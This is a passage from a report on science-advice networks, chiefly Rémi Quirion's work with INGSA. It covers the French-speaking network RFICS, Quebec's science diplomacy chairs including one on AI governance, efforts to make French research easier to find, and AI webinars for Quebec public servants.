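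Governments still have reason to pay attention to INGSA as well as the UN panel, because somebody has to turn a global assessment into advice on a particular decision. In the case of the rural clinics, an adviser who had read the September brief would ask whether the system can act on its own and who could shut it down. The adviser could also help with the panel's dilemma about late evidence. Limiting the system to giving advice would do little harm if the risk turned out to be small, so the ministry need not wait for proof before doing it. Closing the service would harm patients much more, so it should require stronger evidence.

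Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. He fears that governments will repeat this omission in policies based on the panel's report, but he agrees with one passage in the report that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

He has a point, but a definition of AI does not have to settle who is responsible. The EU's AI Act separately defines an AI system and the "provider" who develops it, then puts legal duties on the provider. A ministry that copied only the first definition into a bill could produce a law that gives nobody any legal duties. A competent adviser would catch this, but a panel of 40 people cannot check every country's draft legislation.

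The case for INGSA therefore depends on whether it trains people to do this work. It has members in far more countries than the panel does and already runs courses for advisers, but there is little sign so far that it teaches them to use AI assessments. The Kigali simulation would be an easy place to start. Participants could read the UN panel's September brief and a report of an uncontrolled AI agent in a neighbouring country's health system, then have an hour to advise the minister.

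## Quirion's work in French-speaking networks

On 7 December 2017, nearly four years before he became INGSA's president, Quirion told a group of French legislators that he was still the network's only French speaker. He probably meant among the people who ran it, since he also mentioned a summer school on science advice held in Dakar a few months earlier. He wanted more French speakers from Europe and Africa to join, and as chief scientist he later had public money to spend on that.

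### The 2017 hearing in Paris

The legislators belonged to the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. That morning, Quirion was scheduled to explain his job before Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, reported on his progress towards a national AI strategy, which the government had asked him to propose. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017), the official record, shows that Quirion also talked about AI, at the end of his opening statement. He left for a meeting at the OECD before Villani gave his report.

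Quirion's remarks on AI in 2017 were mostly about keeping researchers, as one would expect from the head of a research funder. Montreal had become an international centre for AI within two or three years, largely thanks to Yoshua Bengio's team, and Google, Amazon and Facebook had taken notice. One local start-up, Element AI, was hiring ten PhDs a week, most of them from outside Canada. Quirion worried that Montreal would lose its best people to San Francisco, Boston or Seattle, and that companies were hiring students before they finished their degrees, which would leave universities short of researchers. He also expected AI to change law, public safety and health care considerably, and wanted future workers to be ready for it. He did not mention accidents or misuse.

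Villani admired how Montreal had presented itself. He said its AI researchers had seemed as free as Americans and as ethical as Europeans, though he admitted this was a caricature. He thought this image had helped them raise money.

Most of the session was about how a government uses science, and Quirion described one case where the government took his advice and one where it did not. Studies had shown that people fishing in winter often used live bait from an invasive species of carp. He proposed a ban on live bait, and the government agreed, even though the ban affected tourism. He also suggested that a logging company use a different road in northern Quebec to protect migrating caribou, but the government refused for economic reasons.

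Villani said that France had no equivalent of Quebec's chief scientist, and that the research council attached to its prime minister had not met for about two years. This was a practical obstacle to spreading science advice in French. Much of INGSA's early leadership came from countries with a chief science adviser, and advice on how to do that job is of limited use in a country without one.

### The French-speaking network for science advice

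INGSA devoted a day of its 2021 Montreal conference to the French-speaking world. In its report on the discussions, the office of the Scientifique en chef du Québec (2023) concluded that cultural differences lead French-speaking states to make different choices about science advice. The discussions led to the Réseau francophone international en conseil scientifique (RFICS), a network for people who advise governments and parliaments in French.

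A call for proposals to run the network went out in April 2022, and Quirion announced the winning team on 3 November. According to INGSA's *Réseau Francophone International en Conseil Scientifique* page, the FRQ promised $1.5 million over five years and partner universities nearly $800,000. Together, that is roughly $460,000 a year for a secretariat in Quebec and branches in Europe and Africa. The FRQ's *Budget* (2022) form for the network ends with the 2026–2027 financial year, so the original funding is nearly over, and it is unclear who will pay for the network after that.

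The director is Mathieu Ouimet, a political scientist at Université Laval, which houses the secretariat. According to INGSA's profile *Prof Mathieu Ouimet*, he studies how governments and parliaments use evidence. Damien Cesselin, a senior official of the assembly of French-speaking parliamentarians, was to lead the work in Europe, and Mahaman Tidjani Alou of Abdou Moumouni University in Niamey was to lead it in Africa.

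INGSA supported the founding of RFICS and lists it as a division, but RFICS has its own director, budget and members. Its work is therefore not automatically Quirion's, even though he was president of INGSA and headed the agency that provided most of the money.

Quirion's role was mainly to start and promote the network. The launch programme, the Scientifique en chef du Québec's *S'informer, décider et… faire une différence* (2022), lists him as presenting the secretariat under both his titles. More than 300 people attended in Montreal or online, according to Université Laval's *Le Réseau francophone international en conseil scientifique est né* (2022). An FRQ travel disclosure (2023) shows that he went to the summit of French-speaking countries in Tunisia the month of the launch and held meetings about RFICS in Cape Town in December.

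He also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the network's purpose is to expand the capacity to advise elected representatives and senior officials throughout the French-speaking world, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In 2024–2025, RFICS invited him to speak at a webinar on the role of a chief scientist. The Fonds de recherche du Québec lists a September 2025 board meeting of the Académie internationale de la Francophonie scientifique among the reasons for his trip to Paris, Rabat and Pretoria.

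RFICS does research and training, and much of its visible work is research on science advice. With CIRST, a Quebec research centre, it offered $50,000 for a one-year postdoctoral position in the field (*Concours de stage postdoctoral RFICS*, 2024). It has also set up a unit to connect researchers who study the subject, and holds a yearly colloquium at the congress of Acfas, Quebec's main association for science in French.

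The colloquium is less international than the network's name suggests. Four professors at Quebec universities organised the May 2025 colloquium. The 2026 committee included an official from Cameroon's research ministry, but RFICS's *Appel à communications* (2026) warned that a Canadian visa can take more than six months. It encouraged people abroad who wanted to come in person to start applying for the 2027 edition, though they could still take part by video.

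Neither that call for papers nor RFICS's *Appel à communications* (2025) lists AI as a theme. Both cover how politicians use science, how they deal with disagreement among experts and what science can do in a crisis. In 2026 the organisers added the question of which ways of presenting science to decision-makers work. A paper comparing briefs written by people and by AI would fit this last theme. It is unclear whether RFICS has ever offered a webinar or course on AI, or published anything about it.

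### Eight chairs in science diplomacy

AI is a clearer part of Quirion's other large project of these years, a group of research chairs in science diplomacy. Science diplomacy means using science in relations between states and diplomacy to help science. A research chair pays for a professor and a team to work on one subject for several years.

On 3 October 2024, the day before a summit of French-speaking countries opened in France, the FRQ, Université Laval and Sorbonne Université signed a declaration of intent to create the first chair. In its announcement, Université Laval (2024) listed generative AI among the global challenges that call for science diplomacy. Quirion said in the same announcement that he saw the chair as the first of a series.

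In January 2025 the FRQ opened a programme that led to seven more chairs, and the whole network started work on 25 March 2026. The subjects and partners below come from *Quebec launches network of reseach chairs in science diplomacy*, an article Quirion wrote with colleagues for University Affairs.

| Chairholder | Quebec university | Subject | Partners include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna-Lena Rüland | Laval | Science diplomacy in general | Sorbonne Université |
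| Catherine Régis | Montréal | Global governance of AI | Oxford, Geneva, Yaoundé 2 |
| Pooneh Maghoul | Polytechnique Montréal | The Arctic and outer space | UN University, Paris-Saclay |
| Dominique Robert | Rimouski | Managing fish stocks | University of Tokyo |
| Ebenezer Kwofie | McGill | Food security in Africa | African Academy of Sciences |
| Annie Chaloux | Sherbrooke | Climate | Grenoble Alpes, Inria |
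| Carmen Dionne | Trois-Rivières | Inclusion in early childhood education | Universities in Colombia and Senegal |
| Hugo Asselin | Abitibi-Témiscamingue | Indigenous knowledge | Council for Scientific and Industrial Research |

Only Régis's chair is about AI. The climate chair partners with Inria, a digital research institute, and the Arctic and space chair plans to train "techno-diplomats", but neither is about digital technology.

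Régis is a law professor. Her team will study how science diplomacy could help countries govern AI, and how AI could help people who work in science diplomacy. It plans to keep an up-to-date map of AI governance initiatives around the world, write policy briefs, and train diplomats and officials to use AI appropriately. The map could help a small foreign ministry choose which of many international meetings to attend.

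Régis also co-directs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute, according to *Portrait de Catherine Régis*, a profile by the Montreal AI institute Mila. That should put her in regular contact with people who test whether AI systems are safe, which a map of treaties and committees cannot show. Her partners include universities in Cameroon, Senegal and Benin, so the work could reach French-speaking African governments fairly directly. However, the chair is less than a year old, and these are still plans.

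In the article, Quirion and his co-authors listed the rapid development of AI first among issues for science diplomacy, but did not say what governments should do about it. In a later commentary, *Making Science Diplomacy (SD) Work*, Quirion, Corbeil and Morissette (2026) wrote that Quebec had included science diplomacy in its new international policy in June 2026, after lobbying by the chief scientist and other researchers. All three work in INGSA's Office of the President, so they were partly describing their own success. Still, a place in official policy may help the chairs outlast Quirion's time in office.

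### Making research in French easier to find

Quirion also worked on a more basic problem, that people often cannot find research written in French. Search engines may rank it below work in English, and databases may leave it out. Reviewers can also exclude it, as the Behavioural Insights Team did when it limited its review of technology and growth to studies in English.

Quebec and France announced a partnership on this problem on 14 May 2024. Quirion attended the announcement, as did Étienne Ghys, a mathematician and one of the two permanent secretaries of the French Academy of Sciences, according to CNW's *Création d'un partenariat Québec-France sur la découvrabilité des contenus scientifiques francophones* (2024). The governments call their aim "découvrabilité", or discoverability. Paul de Sinety, the French official responsible for language policy, had explained the idea the year before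 at a forum on science in French. According to the FRQ's summary of his talk (2023), he said the two governments wanted French-language research to be more visible and easier to find online. He also argued that people need science in their own languages if it is to take root in their societies.

Quirion and Ghys co-chair the partnership's scientific committee. Its job is to describe the current situation and make general recommendations, which the two governments will use to develop a joint strategy. In April 2025, about 30 people attended the first meeting of the partnership's governing body, in Paris and online. It is unclear whether the committee has finished its work.

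The FRQ's account of the partnership does not mention AI, but Quebec did include machine translation in a separate agreement with the Université de Montréal, according to CNW's *Québec poursuit ses efforts de promotion et de valorisation du français*. Under that agreement, Vincent Larivière and his team are to look for ways to increase the amount of French-language research from Quebec and make it easier to find, with translation as one option. Good translation would bring French papers to readers who know only English. It would also let French readers follow research published in English, which could work against the policy by giving scientists less reason to write in French.

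In December 2024, on Quirion's initiative, the FRQ invited proposals for four new journals in French. Two would cover several disciplines, one would cover health, and one would cover science and engineering. The FRQ already supported about 60 French-language journals, but those were in the humanities and social sciences.

### Webinars for Quebec's public servants

Quirion's office offered training on AI in Quebec, separately from RFICS. In 2023 it set up the Forum sciences et politiques du Québec, a group for people who work between research and government. In 2024–2025 the forum and the province's Treasury Board secretariat ran 18 webinars on climate change, AI and disinformation. The Fonds de recherche du Québec reports that nearly 3,600 people took part, 89% of them from Quebec's public service.

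That is an average of about 200 people per webinar, and some probably attended more than one. The high share of public servants is more impressive, because they make up only 20% of the forum's members, while 65% come from research and innovation. Working with the Treasury Board secretariat probably helped the forum reach officials who would not have joined a group about science policy.

The FRQ names AI as a webinar theme but gives no titles, speakers or number of sessions on it, so the content of the AI webinars is unknown. They may have covered how to use a chatbot at work, how to judge a supplier's claims or how to regulate the technology, each of which would require different training for officials. The FRQ also does not report whether anyone worked differently afterwards.

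In November 2024 the forum published a study by Quebec's school of public administration, the ÉNAP, on how public servants currently use evidence in general. The researchers planned a second phase for autumn 2025, on the effects of the most promising methods and what helps ministries put them into practice.
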